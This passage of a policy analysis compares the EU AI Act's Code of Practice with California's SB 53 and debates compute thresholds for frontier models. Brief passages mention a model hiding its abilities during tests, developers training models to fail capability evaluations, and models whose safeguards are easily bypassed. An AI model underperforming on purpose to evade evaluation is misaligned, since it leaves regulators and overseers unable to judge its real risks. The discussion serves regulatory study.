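Once a model is in the upper layer, its provider has four duties under Article 55 of the act, as listed by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University: evaluating the model, assessing and mitigating systemic risks, tracking and reporting serious incidents, and keeping the model secure. The Safety and Security chapter by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, turns these into a cycle in which the provider identifies the risks, analyses them, decides whether they are acceptable and, if they aren't, adds safeguards and starts again.

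Four risks go on the list for every model:

- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks:** the model enables attacks or accidents involving such weapons or materials. This includes making it much easier for malicious people to get started, or greatly increasing the harm they could do.
- **Loss of control:** people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down the model.
- **Cyber offence:** the model enables large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks, including attacks on critical infrastructure.
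- **Harmful manipulation:** the model enables someone to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or high-stakes decision-makers, through persuasion, deception or personalised targeting.

The first three resemble SB 53's catastrophic risks, but the Code sets no minimum for deaths or dollar losses and doesn't require the harm to come from a single incident. The Code's definition of cyber risk also includes help to human attackers, which SB 53's cyberattack clause seems to leave out. The American laws have no equivalent of the fourth risk.

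Signatories must also look for other systemic risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights, and society as a whole. The Code gives examples to consider, including major accidents, discrimination, loss of privacy, environmental damage and concentration of power. After a dispute over the Code's drafts, fundamental rights were placed in this wider search rather than among the four compulsory risks.

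A provider starts with a broad search for risks but keeps only those that are systemic. A systemic risk must be specific to high-impact capabilities, have a significant effect on the EU market, and be able to spread at scale as other companies build on the model. Suppose a provider finds that its model ranks job applicants unfairly. If much weaker models do the same, the provider can argue that the risk isn't specific to high-impact capabilities and drop it. The provider would still have to describe its search to regulators.

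The EU's list, unlike California's closed one, therefore consists of four fixed risks and any others that each provider identifies for itself. Providers could identify many more risks or almost none, depending on how they apply the three conditions and how hard the Commission presses them.

### Analysing the risks

For each risk on its list, the signatory writes scenarios of how the harm might happen, then estimates its probability and severity. It also gathers outside evidence, such as incident data and expert forecasts, and tests the model. The tests may include question sets, deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave, and "uplift studies", which compare how well people do a task with and without the model's help.

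Testing that fails to bring out a model's full abilities can make a dangerous model look safe. The Code therefore requires testers to be at least as good at bringing out those abilities as the people who might misuse the model in the scenario. Testers must also allow for the possibility that the model will hide its abilities during a test. Independent outside evaluators must take part unless the model is similar to, or safer than, one that has already passed, or the signatory can't find a qualified evaluator despite an early search.

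A signatory may estimate a risk without numbers, by describing it as "moderate" or placing it in a grid of probability against impact. Koessler and colleagues argue that nobody can yet estimate these risks reliably, so allowing this is sensible, but it makes one provider's estimates hard to compare with another's.

### Risk tiers and the decision to proceed

A signatory decides whether a risk is acceptable by comparing the model with "systemic risk tiers", levels of risk that the signatory defines mainly by what a model can do. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be above the model's current level. The signatory must use tiers for the four compulsory risks, but can use other criteria for the rest if tiers don't suit them. It must also leave a safety margin, because its tests may have missed something and its safeguards may fail.

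As under SB 53, each company sets these tiers itself, so one developer can choose a laxer biological tier than another. But under the Code, both must justify their tiers to the Commission's AI Office and keep their whole approach at least "state-of-the-art". The Office can compare the two justifications and ask the laxer company why its tier is so high.

Under the Code, signatories may also go ahead with developing, selling or using a model only if they determine that its systemic risks are acceptable. Otherwise, they must withhold, restrict or withdraw the model as necessary, add safeguards and repeat the cycle. This rule resembles the "unreasonable risk" clause of SB 1047, but a Californian court would have decided what was unreasonable under that bill, whereas under the Code the company makes the first judgement using its own criteria.

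The safeguards must withstand people who try to defeat them, for example with prompts meant to get round a model's refusals. For security, the Code describes one kind of attacker as a group roughly equal to ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on an attack. Providers don't have to apply these security measures to a model that is less capable than one whose parameters anyone can already download, presumably because a thief would gain little.

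A signatory runs the full cycle before release and repeats it when something seriously undermines its case that the risks are acceptable. This could be a serious incident, access to new tools or an increase in inference compute. Samwald and colleagues include inference compute in the second stage even though the 10^25 threshold does not count it. But this applies only to models that have already reached the upper layer, so a smaller model that becomes dangerous through heavy use of inference compute gets no such review.

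### The Framework and the Model Report

The Code requires two main documents. One, the Framework, describes the company's general approach, including its tiers, the safeguards each tier would require, and who is responsible for what. It must also forecast when the company will have a model above the highest tier its models have reached so far, which gives the AI Office some warning. After the company puts a model on the market, it reviews the Framework at least once a year.

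The Model Report explains in detail why the risks of a particular model are acceptable and what would make that explanation fail. It also includes the evaluation results and, for each relevant evaluation, at least five random samples of test inputs and the model's outputs. Officials can use these samples to check whether a reported failure was real or had another cause, such as a badly written question.

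The AI Office receives both documents essentially unredacted, but the public may get less than it does under SB 53. Signatories must publish summaries only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or mitigate systemic risks. Compared with California, the EU relies more on its officials and less on readers outside government to spot a weak safety plan.

The Code's incident rules are also stricter than California's. The deadline for a first report to the AI Office depends on the harm, and starts when the company learns that its model was involved:

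| Harm | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model's parameters | 5 days |
| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights law | 15 days |

A company must report harm even if it only suspects a reasonable likelihood that its model caused it. It must also report theft of the model's parameters even if nobody is killed or injured, whereas SB 53 requires a death or injury. Companies don't have to report near misses separately, but they must consider them when they review their risks.

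### A model of 3 × 10^25 FLOP

Suppose a company plans a general language model with 250 billion parameters, all used for every token, and 20 trillion training tokens. The standard formula gives 6 × (250 × 10^9) × (20 × 10^12), or 3 × 10^25 FLOP. This is three times the EU's threshold and 30% of California's. If the company has never trained a larger model, SB 53 requires nothing of it.

In the EU, the company must notify the Commission within two weeks of passing 10^25 FLOP, or of knowing that it will. It can calculate its training compute before training starts, so it will probably have to notify early. If it has signed the Code, it must have a finished Framework within four weeks of the notification and at least two weeks before release. The Framework must name the people responsible for managing risk. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*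 (2026) divides this work into overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring the owners, and providing assurance that the arrangement is adequate.

During training, the company runs light, often automated tests at points it has chosen in advance. Before release, it does the full assessment. Under the Code, 20 business days of testing per evaluation is adequate in most cases.

For the biological part, suppose the company tests how often novices produce a workable plan for a set of hazardous laboratory tasks, and they succeed 10% of the time without the model. The company has set its first tier at 30% with the model's help and its second at 60%. Novices with the model succeed 55% of the time, so the model has clearly reached the first tier. It is only five percentage points below the second, so if the testers might have missed some of its ability, a careful company would treat it as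 having reached that tier too. The company would then need a third tier, because the Code requires at least one that the model hasn't reached.

The company now trains the model to refuse such requests, adds a filter and tests again with people trying to get past both. If the success rate falls to 12%, the company may reasonably decide that the biological risk is acceptable. It must make a similar decision about cyber offence, loss of control, manipulation and any other systemic risk it has found, and about the overall risk. Outside evaluators also test the model. The company sends its Model Report to the AI Office by the day of release, or up to 15 business days later if it provides an interim report and the office agrees that it is acting in good faith. After release, the company monitors how people use the model, reports serious incidents and generally updates the report every six months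 while the model is among the company's most capable.

Meta's Llama 3 405B is a real model of about this size. The Austrian regulator estimates that its training took 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, according to Digital Magazin. But Meta released it in 2024, and providers have until August 2, 2027 to make models released before August 2025 comply with the act, according to Mondaq's *AI Act Implementation*.

### Legal force and signatories

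Article 55 binds every provider in the upper layer, while the Code is voluntary. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* calls the Code an adequate tool for showing compliance and says signatories will have less paperwork and more legal certainty. Providers that don't sign must show compliance by other means, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*. The Code's text says that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance. If a signatory released a model despite an unacceptable risk, the Commission would have to show that this breached Article 55, and it could use the Code to support its argument about what Article 55 requires.

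By August 2026, 21 organisations had signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, as it had announced in July 2025 (Reuters, *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security*, 2025), so it must show in some other way that it meets the transparency and copyright duties. Meta has not signed (Soares, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, 2026), and the Chinese developers Alibaba and DeepSeek are not on the list of signatories.

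A company can sign without having a model in the upper layer, so the number of signatures is a poor guide to how many companies have safety duties. When drafting the chapter, its chairs assumed that only about 5 to 15 providers would have such models, according to their statement on the Future of Life Institute's website.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties have applied to providers of new models since August 2, 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until August 2, 2026. It can now investigate providers, order corrective measures and impose fines. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, the Commission can demand documents and other information under Article 91, a power it first used in August 2026. If the answers are insufficient, it can evaluate the model itself under Article 92.

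Corrective measures can go as far as requiring a provider to withdraw its model from the EU market. Fines can reach 3% of a provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum fine is €600 million, compared with $1 million per violation under SB 53.

The Commission doesn't approve models before release, so a provider that wrongly judges its model's risks acceptable can still put it on sale. If the Commission finds the mistake in time, it can order the model withdrawn before anyone is harmed, which an injunction under SB 1047 could also have done. How often it finds such mistakes will depend largely on how closely its staff read the Model Reports.

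### Is the threshold still 10^25?

The Commission has not changed the figure. Article 51 allows it to do so, and requires it to when a change is necessary to reflect the state of the art, for example because algorithms have improved. The Commission would use a delegated act, a rule it can adopt under the existing law, so legislators wouldn't have to pass a new AI Act.

In February 2026, the Commission's priorities for the year included a review of the threshold, while work on the systemic-risk criteria had low priority, according to an internal note described in LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). By April, experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update the figure, but it had not committed to doing so, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*. He wrote that observers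 expected tens of models to pass 10^25 in the coming months. One provider can have several such models, so this doesn't by itself contradict the chairs' assumption of 5 to 15 providers, but it suggests the AI Office will have many more Model Reports to read.

The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the AI Act that took effect in July 2026, postponed other parts of the act but did not change the threshold, which was still 10^25 in the official text in November 2026. If the Commission raised it to California's 10^26, the 3 × 10^25 model would no longer be presumed to have high-impact capabilities. The company would have safety duties only if other evidence showed such capabilities or the Commission designated the model.

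## Why does the compute test come first?

All of these laws first select models by the number of operations used to train them, although their drafters feared weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. Heim and Koessler give the fullest defence of starting with compute. They would use it only as a first filter to decide which developers' models must be examined, which is a more modest claim than critics sometimes assume.

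### The case for compute

The defence depends mostly on scaling laws, the measured patterns that link compute to ability. Prediction error falls fairly smoothly as compute grows, but practical abilities improve less evenly. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* gives the example of GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model whose smaller versions could hardly add or multiply. At about 2 × 10^22 training operations, scores on an arithmetic test suddenly rose well above chance. Some researchers think such jumps come from all-or-nothing scoring, which gives no credit for a nearly right answer. That may make little difference to a regulator, since a cyberattack also either works or fails. A company training the largest model yet can't be sure what it will be able to do, which is a reason to start with the largest models.

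A company can estimate its training compute in advance, so a law can require it to protect the model's parameters from the first day of training. If coverage depended on testing the finished model, thieves could take the parameters before anyone knew the law applied.

With the methods available at the time, a developer also has to train a weaker model to stay below a compute threshold, but may be able to train a model to fail a test of dangerous abilities while keeping those abilities. Hyperdimensional's *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective* objects that thresholds give developers another reason to find ways of using less compute. That is true, but developers already have a strong reason because compute is expensive. The extra incentive probably matters most to a developer whose next model would be just above the threshold.

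Most small developers are out of scope because they can't afford such large training runs. Heim and Koessler estimated in 2024 that a final training run would cost about $7 million at 10^25 operations and $70 million at 10^26, assuming an optimistic rental price and excluding staff and earlier experiments. But the computing power available per dollar from AI chips had been doubling about every 2.1 years. If that continued for a decade, the $70 million run would cost less than $3 million. SB 53's revenue test would still exempt small companies from most of the act's duties, but the EU would have to raise its threshold or regulate more of them.

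Heim and Koessler conclude that a crude measure such as training compute should mostly trigger light duties, such as notifying a regulator and testing the model, and that a more accurate measure should decide the heavier ones. They allow some early precautions based on compute alone, as long as the developer can drop them if the model turns out to be harmless. Other laws already use crude thresholds this way. The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to assess their risks once they have 45 million monthly users in the EU, although reaching that number doesn't in itself make a platform harmful.

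### Why a hazard test makes a poor gate

Suppose a legislature dropped the compute threshold and wrote a law for any model that gives serious help with a biological weapon. No developer would know whether the law applied until someone had tested its model. The legislature could make every developer test, but that rule would be much wider than the one it replaced. Otherwise, a company could avoid every duty under the law by not testing. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) draws a similar warning from earlier AI policy in New York, that widespread inaction can defeat a rule when companies alone decide whether it covers them.

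Tests are also poor evidence that a model lacks an ability. Small changes in a question's wording can greatly change a model's answers, so a model may fail only because the tester worded the question badly. Heim and Koessler add that companies can pick the tests that suit them.

Even a careful experiment can fail to settle the question. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of whether language models help beginners with laboratory skills that someone could misuse. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience worked without guidance on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. About half, chosen at random, had the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety classifiers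 switched off. The others had only the internet.

The primary result was the share of people who completed all three central tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless stand-in virus. Four of the 77 people with the models completed all three (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 without them (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with the models cutting a beginner's chance of success to about a quarter of what it would be without them, or more than doubling it.

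The researchers had planned for much higher success rates, about 19% without the models and 40% with them. Because so few people succeeded, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. Other results suggested that the models helped a little. People who had them did better at growing cells (68.8% against 55.3%), although this could be chance, and more of them completed 21 of the 22 tracked steps. After seeing the low completion rates, the researchers designed a separate analysis that pooled the tasks. It estimated that the models made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval of 0.74 to 2.62, so this result is also consistent with no effect.

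If a law covered any model that raised beginners' success by half or more, eight weeks of testing in a fully equipped laboratory would not have shown whether it applied. Even a clearer result wouldn't have shown whether the law covered a particular model, because participants could switch between models, and two new ones came out before the trial ended. A law based on written biology tests might have given a different answer, since leading models already beat experts on some of them.

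Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as a worst-case estimate, because models, tools and users' skills all keep improving. A developer can describe this kind of uncertainty in a risk assessment and leave a margin of safety, but a scope test has to determine either way whether the law covers a model.

### A screening example

The numbers in this example are all invented. Suppose developers release 1,000 general models in a year, and 10 of them could seriously help someone cause a catastrophe. Ten of the 1,000 used more than 10^26 operations in training, and five of those are dangerous. Another 40 used between 10^25 and 10^26, including three dangerous ones. The other 950 include the remaining two dangerous models.

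A thorough evaluation costs $500,000 per model. It catches 90% of the dangerous models it examines and wrongly flags 5% of the harmless ones.

| Models tested | Number | Cost | Dangerous models never tested | Dangerous models caught (average) | Harmless models flagged (average) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 10^26 | 10 | $5 million | 5 | 4.5 | 0.25 |
| Above 10^25 | 50 | $25 million | 2 | 7.2 | 2.1 |
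| All | 1,000 | $500 million | 0 | 9 | 49.5 |

Lowering the compute threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 costs an extra $20 million and covers three additional dangerous models, at about $7 million each. Testing every model covers the last two, at almost $240 million each. It also raises the share of flagged models that are harmless to about 85%, from less than a quarter at the 10^25 threshold.

These results depend heavily on how much an evaluation costs. At $5,000 each, testing every model would cost only $5 million, and a legislature might well prefer to do that. However, Heim and Koessler suspect that easy tests are also easy to game.

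They depend even more on how dangerous models are distributed by size. If 1% of the models in every size group were dangerous, the 10^25 threshold would cover one dangerous model every two years, on average, and miss the other 19. Picking 50 models at random each year would work just as well. The threshold is worth having only if large models are much more likely to be dangerous than small ones.

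### Newsom's veto message

Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, wrote that a law focused on the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might prove equally or more dangerous. He also thought the bill covered too much, because it applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system, regardless of whether the system worked in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or used sensitive data.

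*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, which defends these thresholds, accepts that small models trained on biological or chemical data can be dangerous, and that some need so little compute that a threshold may be of no practical use against them. Heim and Koessler, who also defend thresholds, would leave such models partly to other rules. They would do the same for unfair decisions in hiring or education, where much of the harm comes from how people use a model and its size matters little.

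Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* argues that, among general models, the dangers regulators worry about will probably appear first in those trained with the most compute, because leading companies keep scaling up. The article treats GPT-4 as a current model, so it provides little evidence of how well this pattern has held since.

In *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, the blogger Zvi argues against regulating how AI is used instead. He says that once a company has built an unsafe system, nobody can enforce limits on what people do with it. According to Legal Dive, Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, said the veto left companies that build powerful AI with "no binding restrictions from U.S. policymakers".

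Wiener's reply is strong, because vetoing the bill did not regulate any small models. If a law misses dangerous small models, that is a reason to add another way to cover them, such as the EU's power to designate models below its threshold.

A year after the veto, Newsom signed SB 53, which has the same compute threshold and lighter duties. That decision is also hard to reconcile with his veto message. The lighter duties follow Heim and Koessler's rule of proportion, but they don't address the small, specialised models he mentioned in the message.

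### Does compute track danger?

In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, the computer scientist Hooker (2024) goes further than Newsom. She calls the relationship between compute and risk "highly uncertain and rapidly changing" and expects thresholds in their current form to fail.

Part of Hooker's evidence is that small models keep overtaking large ones. On a public leaderboard, the best daily scores of models with up to 13 billion parameters rose from an average of about 39% to about 77% in two years. Aya 23, with 8 billion parameters, easily beat the older BLOOM, which has 176 billion. She attributes such gains to better data, better training methods and techniques that developers apply after the main training run.

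Using parameter counts weakens this comparison, because the laws set their thresholds in training operations. By the standard formula, a model with 10 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens uses as much compute as one with 150 billion parameters trained on 1 trillion tokens. Some of the small models may have done better partly because they were trained on far more text.

Better methods reduce the compute an ability requires. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites an estimate that improvements in algorithms have the same effect as doubling training compute every nine months. At that rate, an ability that takes 10^26 operations to reach would take only 10^25 after two and a half years, well below California's threshold.

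Hooker also doubts that anyone can tell where a threshold belongs. Scaling laws predict how well a model guesses the next piece of text, while a legislature wants to know when a model could help someone make a weapon. Programming ability has grown fairly predictably with compute, but other abilities have grown much more erratically, and researchers often fit scaling laws to fewer than 100 models. According to Hooker, none of the governments that chose 10^25 or 10^26 justified that number over a higher or lower one.

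Training compute also leaves out much of what makes a finished system dangerous. Two models with the same training compute get the same treatment even if only one has had safety training. Letting a model reason for longer, or giving it tools, can improve it as much as 5 to 20 times more training compute would, according to an estimate that both sides cite. The upper figure is twice the tenfold gap between the EU's threshold and California's.

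Heim and Koessler discuss Hooker's essay and accept much of this, calling compute "a very crude proxy" for risk. Their main reply is that she misjudges the purpose of a threshold, which is to serve as a first filter. Such a filter can be useful even if it misses some dangerous models, as in the screening example. They also expect large models to benefit from the new techniques at least as much as small ones. Smaller models would then keep improving without overtaking models trained with far more compute, and regulators could allow for future improvements by setting the threshold about ten times lower.

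In 2024, Heim and Koessler thought that techniques applied after training were unlikely to let a model skip several generations of scaling. Less than a year later, Bommasani and colleagues listed the shift of compute from training to inference among the developments making compute thresholds less reliable.

The defenders' reply is most convincing for dangers that nobody has seen yet. If a new ability appears first in the largest models, scrutiny of those models gives people time to study it and prepare defences before smaller developers can reproduce it. The reply is less convincing once the danger is known. A model that gains the same ability two or three years later, with a tenth of the compute, may be just as dangerous, but a fixed threshold won't cover it.

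Regulators could lower the threshold to keep up, but that would cover many more companies, including some with little money. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* counted more than 200 models above 10^23 operations, compared with two in 2017. Heim and Koessler add that a lower threshold may be unnecessary if society has by then learned to cope with what those models can do, though they don't claim to know whether it will.

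Hooker would use a moving threshold instead. Each year regulators would examine roughly the top 5 to 10% of models, ranked by an index that combines compute with other measures, including tests for specific risks. The threshold would adjust to progress without a new law. But regulators would need test results for many models before they could rank them, and a compute filter avoids that work. They would also examine the same share of models every year, however many were dangerous. Hooker does see some advantages in counting operations, since the count is the same on any hardware and cloud companies may be able to infer it.

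### The California Report

After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom asked three scholars to help the state find a better approach, and their working group published its report in June 2025. It compares four kinds of threshold:

| What the threshold measures | Example | When the developer knows | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer | Number of employees | Before training | Misses small companies with influential models |
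| The cost of the model | Training compute | Before training | Predicts risk poorly |
| The model itself | Results on tests of dangerous abilities | After training | Experts don't agree on which tests to trust |
| The model's impact | Number of users | After release | Developers may not know, especially with open models |

Bommasani and colleagues recommend starting from the purpose of the law. If legislators fear misuse, test results fit that purpose best. If they fear the effects of widespread use, they should count users. For practical reasons, they may then choose something easier to measure.

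The report advises against using training compute alone and says that compute thresholds, if legislators want them at all, may work best as an inexpensive first filter. Heim and Koessler recommend the same role more strongly. The report also acknowledges one of their main objections to selecting models by test results, which is that the results arrive too late for any duty that applies during training.

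The two works differ more on whether compute or capabilities are easier for outsiders to check. Heim and Koessler think that cloud companies can verify a developer's compute without seeing its secrets, and that capability tests are harder to verify. Bommasani and colleagues note that outsiders may be able to repeat a test, whereas checking compute may require monitoring the developer's computing resources. Which is easier depends on the model. A cloud company can see how much compute a customer used, but Alibaba hasn't disclosed the compute behind Qwen, which anyone can download and test.

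SB 53 followed only some of this advice. The act uses compute as a filter, and the Department of Technology's yearly review could lead to a different metric as well as a different number, as the report recommended allowing. But the act combines compute with company revenue, and Bommasani and colleagues had cautioned against general measures of company size, citing the Chinese developer DeepSeek as a small company with a very influential model. Revenue matters only after a model has passed the compute threshold, so the revenue test can relieve a company of duties but cannot impose them on a company whose dangerous model falls below that threshold.

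## Which capable general models fall below the compute threshold?

Developers seldom publish how much compute they used to train a model, so counts of the models above each threshold depend mostly on outside estimates. The most complete estimates come from Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that keeps a public database of AI models. Its list of models trained with at least 10^25 operations runs to about mid-2025 and has 33 entries. Epoch could not confidently rule out another 22. Only two models on the list, xAI's Grok-3 (4.6 × 10^26) and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 (1.5 × 10^26), have point estimates above 10^26. Epoch labels the Claude Opus 4 estimate speculative and thinks the true figure is probably between 5 × 10^25 and 2 × 10^26.

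In September 2026, the largest training run known to Epoch AI was still the one for Grok 4, which xAI released in the summer of 2025. It used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. The compute used to train frontier language models has been growing about fivefold a year, so there have probably been larger runs since Grok 4 for which no one has published a figure.

### Had anyone passed 10^26 when SB 53 became law?

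Commentators disagreed about whether any model had reached the threshold. According to Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?*, none had, and the threshold was "several orders of magnitude" above the training runs of the day. Singer and Phillips-Robins wrote in October 2025 that outside analysts thought a few models exceeded it, including recent ones from OpenAI and xAI.

Brookings is wrong about this. Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in 2024, took 3.8 × 10^25 operations to train. California's threshold of 10^26 was less than three times that, and the model was more than a year old when Newsom signed the act. Grok-3 had passed the threshold in February 2025, seven months before the signing. Epoch AI allows for a threefold error in either direction in its most confident estimates, but a third of the estimate for Grok-3 would still be above 10^26.

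"A few" is closer, although it is less certain that OpenAI is among them. GPT-4.5, from early 2025, is the OpenAI model most likely to have exceeded 10^26. Epoch AI first estimated its training compute at 6.4 × 10^25, based on its benchmark scores. Epoch uses models with known compute to fit a curve relating compute to score on each benchmark, then uses those curves to estimate the compute of models whose developers haven't disclosed it. When Epoch tested the method on models with known compute, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, so GPT-4.5 could easily be above 10^26.

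Epoch AI later worked from the hardware instead, estimating that OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 on 40,000 to 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 90 to 165 days. If each chip did 3.5 × 10^14 useful operations a second, a little over a third of its rated speed, the two low figures give about 1.1 × 10^26 operations and the two high ones about 5 × 10^26. GPT-4.5 therefore probably passed California's threshold, but at the low end a slightly less efficient run would have fallen below it.

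| Model | Estimated training compute | Above the EU's 10^25? | Above California's 10^26? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 5 × 10^26 | Yes | Yes |
| Grok-3 | 4.6 × 10^26 | Yes | Yes |
| GPT-4.5 | 6.4 × 10^25 (from test scores); 1.1 to 5 × 10^26 (from hardware) | Yes | Probably |
| Claude Opus 4 | 1.5 × 10^26 | Yes | Uncertain |
| GPT-5 | 6.6 × 10^25 | Yes | Probably not |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10^25 | Yes | No |
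| Qwen-2.5 72B | 7.9 × 10^24 | No | No |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.3 × 10^24 | No | No |

Epoch checked its method on Qwen-2.5 72B, an older Alibaba model, among others. It estimated from test scores that training the model took 1.5 × 10^25 operations, which would have wrongly placed it above the EU's threshold. Estimates like these are good enough for counting models, but a regulator would struggle to prove a violation with them.

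The number of models above the compute thresholds should rise quickly. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027 (10 in its cautious scenario, 80 in its aggressive one) and more than 200 by 2030. The projection counts a model and its later versions as one, so a law that counted each release separately would cover more. The projection also leaves out unannounced models.

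### DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-5

DeepSeek-V3 is a capable general model, but its training compute was only about a third of the EU's threshold and a thirtieth of California's. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) gives the developer's figure of 3.3 × 10^24 operations. The standard formula, which multiplies parameters by training tokens by six, gives the same result. The model uses 37 billion parameters for each token and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the total is 6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12), or 3.3 × 10^24.

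SB 53 also counts compute from later training, and DeepSeek made its reasoning model R1 by training V3 further. But R1 would qualify as a frontier model only if that extra training had used about 29 times as much compute as V3's original run.

Singer and Phillips-Robins use DeepSeek's models as their example of models that the threshold misses. Tests by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation indicated that outsiders could hijack these models, or use prompts to get around their safeguards, far more easily than they could with similar models from OpenAI and Anthropic. The tests are stronger evidence of weak safeguards than of dangerous abilities. But a model with weak safeguards can do the same damage with less ability, and the scope test considers neither safeguards nor ability.

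GPT-5 is a more surprising case because it was OpenAI's best model when it came out in August 2025. Rahman cites an Epoch estimate that it took 6.6 × 10^25 operations to train, which is above the EU's threshold but only two-thirds of California's. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) supports the view that GPT-5 used relatively little compute. OpenAI had found that it could gain more from post-training, the extra training after the main run, than from a larger main run. It used a smaller model, probably because post-training one the size of GPT-4.5 this heavily would have taken too long while competitors were catching up.

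The estimate for GPT-5 is much less secure than the one for DeepSeek-V3. If it is too low by just over half, GPT-5 was above 10^26. The result also depends on which training is counted. The text that AGORA reproduces adds the compute used for "fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" to that of the original run. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, is the main method for training models to reason through hard problems.

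Post-training used to take about 1% as much compute as the main run, so leaving it out of the total made little difference. Epoch AI cites an estimate that developers have since been able to increase it tenfold every four months. At that rate, it would grow from 1% of the main run to half of it in about seven months. If the figure of 6.6 × 10^25 covers only GPT-5's main run, post-training might have taken the model past the threshold. If it covers all training up to release, which is closer to Epoch's usage, GPT-5 stayed below the threshold.

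A developer also has to add the compute from each update to a model's total. Suppose a model starts at 6.6 × 10^25 operations and each update adds another 10^25. The fourth update would push the total past 10^26 and make it a frontier model, even if that update improved it no more than each of the first three had.

OpenAI would probably be a large frontier developer anyway because of GPT-4.5. But the act's main duties still wouldn't cover GPT-5, since the framework, the risk summaries and the incident reports all concern the developer's frontier models. A company can therefore have to give the state a risk assessment for a large model but not for a better one trained with less compute.

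In the two and a half years after GPT-4, most of the best models used less than three times its compute, according to Epoch AI. GPT-4 took an estimated 2.1 × 10^25 operations, so most of the best models of that period were probably below 10^26. The biggest models were often not the best. Epoch analyst Josh You says in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* that he believes OpenAI thought GPT-4.5 was worse at coding than Claude 3.6 Sonnet, a smaller Anthropic model.

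### Could a developer hide a larger run?

A developer can also make a model appear to fall below the threshold by concealing its training. Rahman examines a developer who splits a training run among many small sites connected by ordinary internet lines, each with at most the computing power of 16 H100 chips. The hardware would cost about $31 million for a run of 10^25 operations and $3.8 billion for 10^26.

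On these figures, hidden training looks like a poor way to avoid SB 53. Slow connections and small memories waste so much computation that the $3.8 billion run would produce a model only as good as one trained with about 2.1 × 10^25 operations in a normal data centre. A developer who wanted to avoid the act could legally and openly train a much better model with just under 10^26 operations. Hidden sites would be more useful for evading a treaty that banned large runs, and Rahman's limit of 16 chips is based on a proposal for such a treaty.

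Reporting a false compute figure would be simpler. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, points out that the EU's threshold and the American reporting order that preceded the state laws both relied on developers' own figures, with no independent technical way to check them.

### Better algorithms

If better training methods cut the compute needed for a fixed ability by a factor of r each year, the time t for a tenfold fall is

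t = ln 10 / ln r

Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, take a rate of 2.8 a year from earlier research on language models. Rounding the rate up to 3 makes little difference, but doubling that to 6 makes a large difference.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Time to fall from 10^26 to 10^25 | Time for GPT-5's ability to fall below 10^25 |
|---|---|---|
| 2.8-fold | 2.2 years | 1.8 years |
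| 3-fold | 2.1 years | 1.7 years |
| 6-fold | 1.3 years | 1.1 years |

The last column starts from the 6.6 × 10^25 estimate. At the threefold rate, a developer could match GPT-5 by the spring of 2027 without reaching the EU's threshold. At the sixfold rate, this was already possible by September 2026.

Progress also comes in jumps, so a steady yearly rate is a simplification. Epoch AI estimates that the reasoning methods developed around September 2024 cut the size of the main training run needed for a given performance roughly tenfold. In its example, a developer who would have spent $200 million on the main run and $2 million on post-training could get the same overall performance by spending only $20 million on the main run and the same amount on post-training. The estimate is based on limited data, and the saving varies between benchmarks. If it is roughly right, these methods reduced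 the training needed by about as much as two years of ordinary progress.

Cheaper chips let more developers afford to train models with 10^26 operations, so a law with that threshold covers more models. Better algorithms, however, reduce the compute that any particular ability requires. By 2030, officials could have 200 models to supervise and still have no authority over a newer model that falls below the threshold but has all the abilities that worried legislators in 2025.

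### Reuse and distillation

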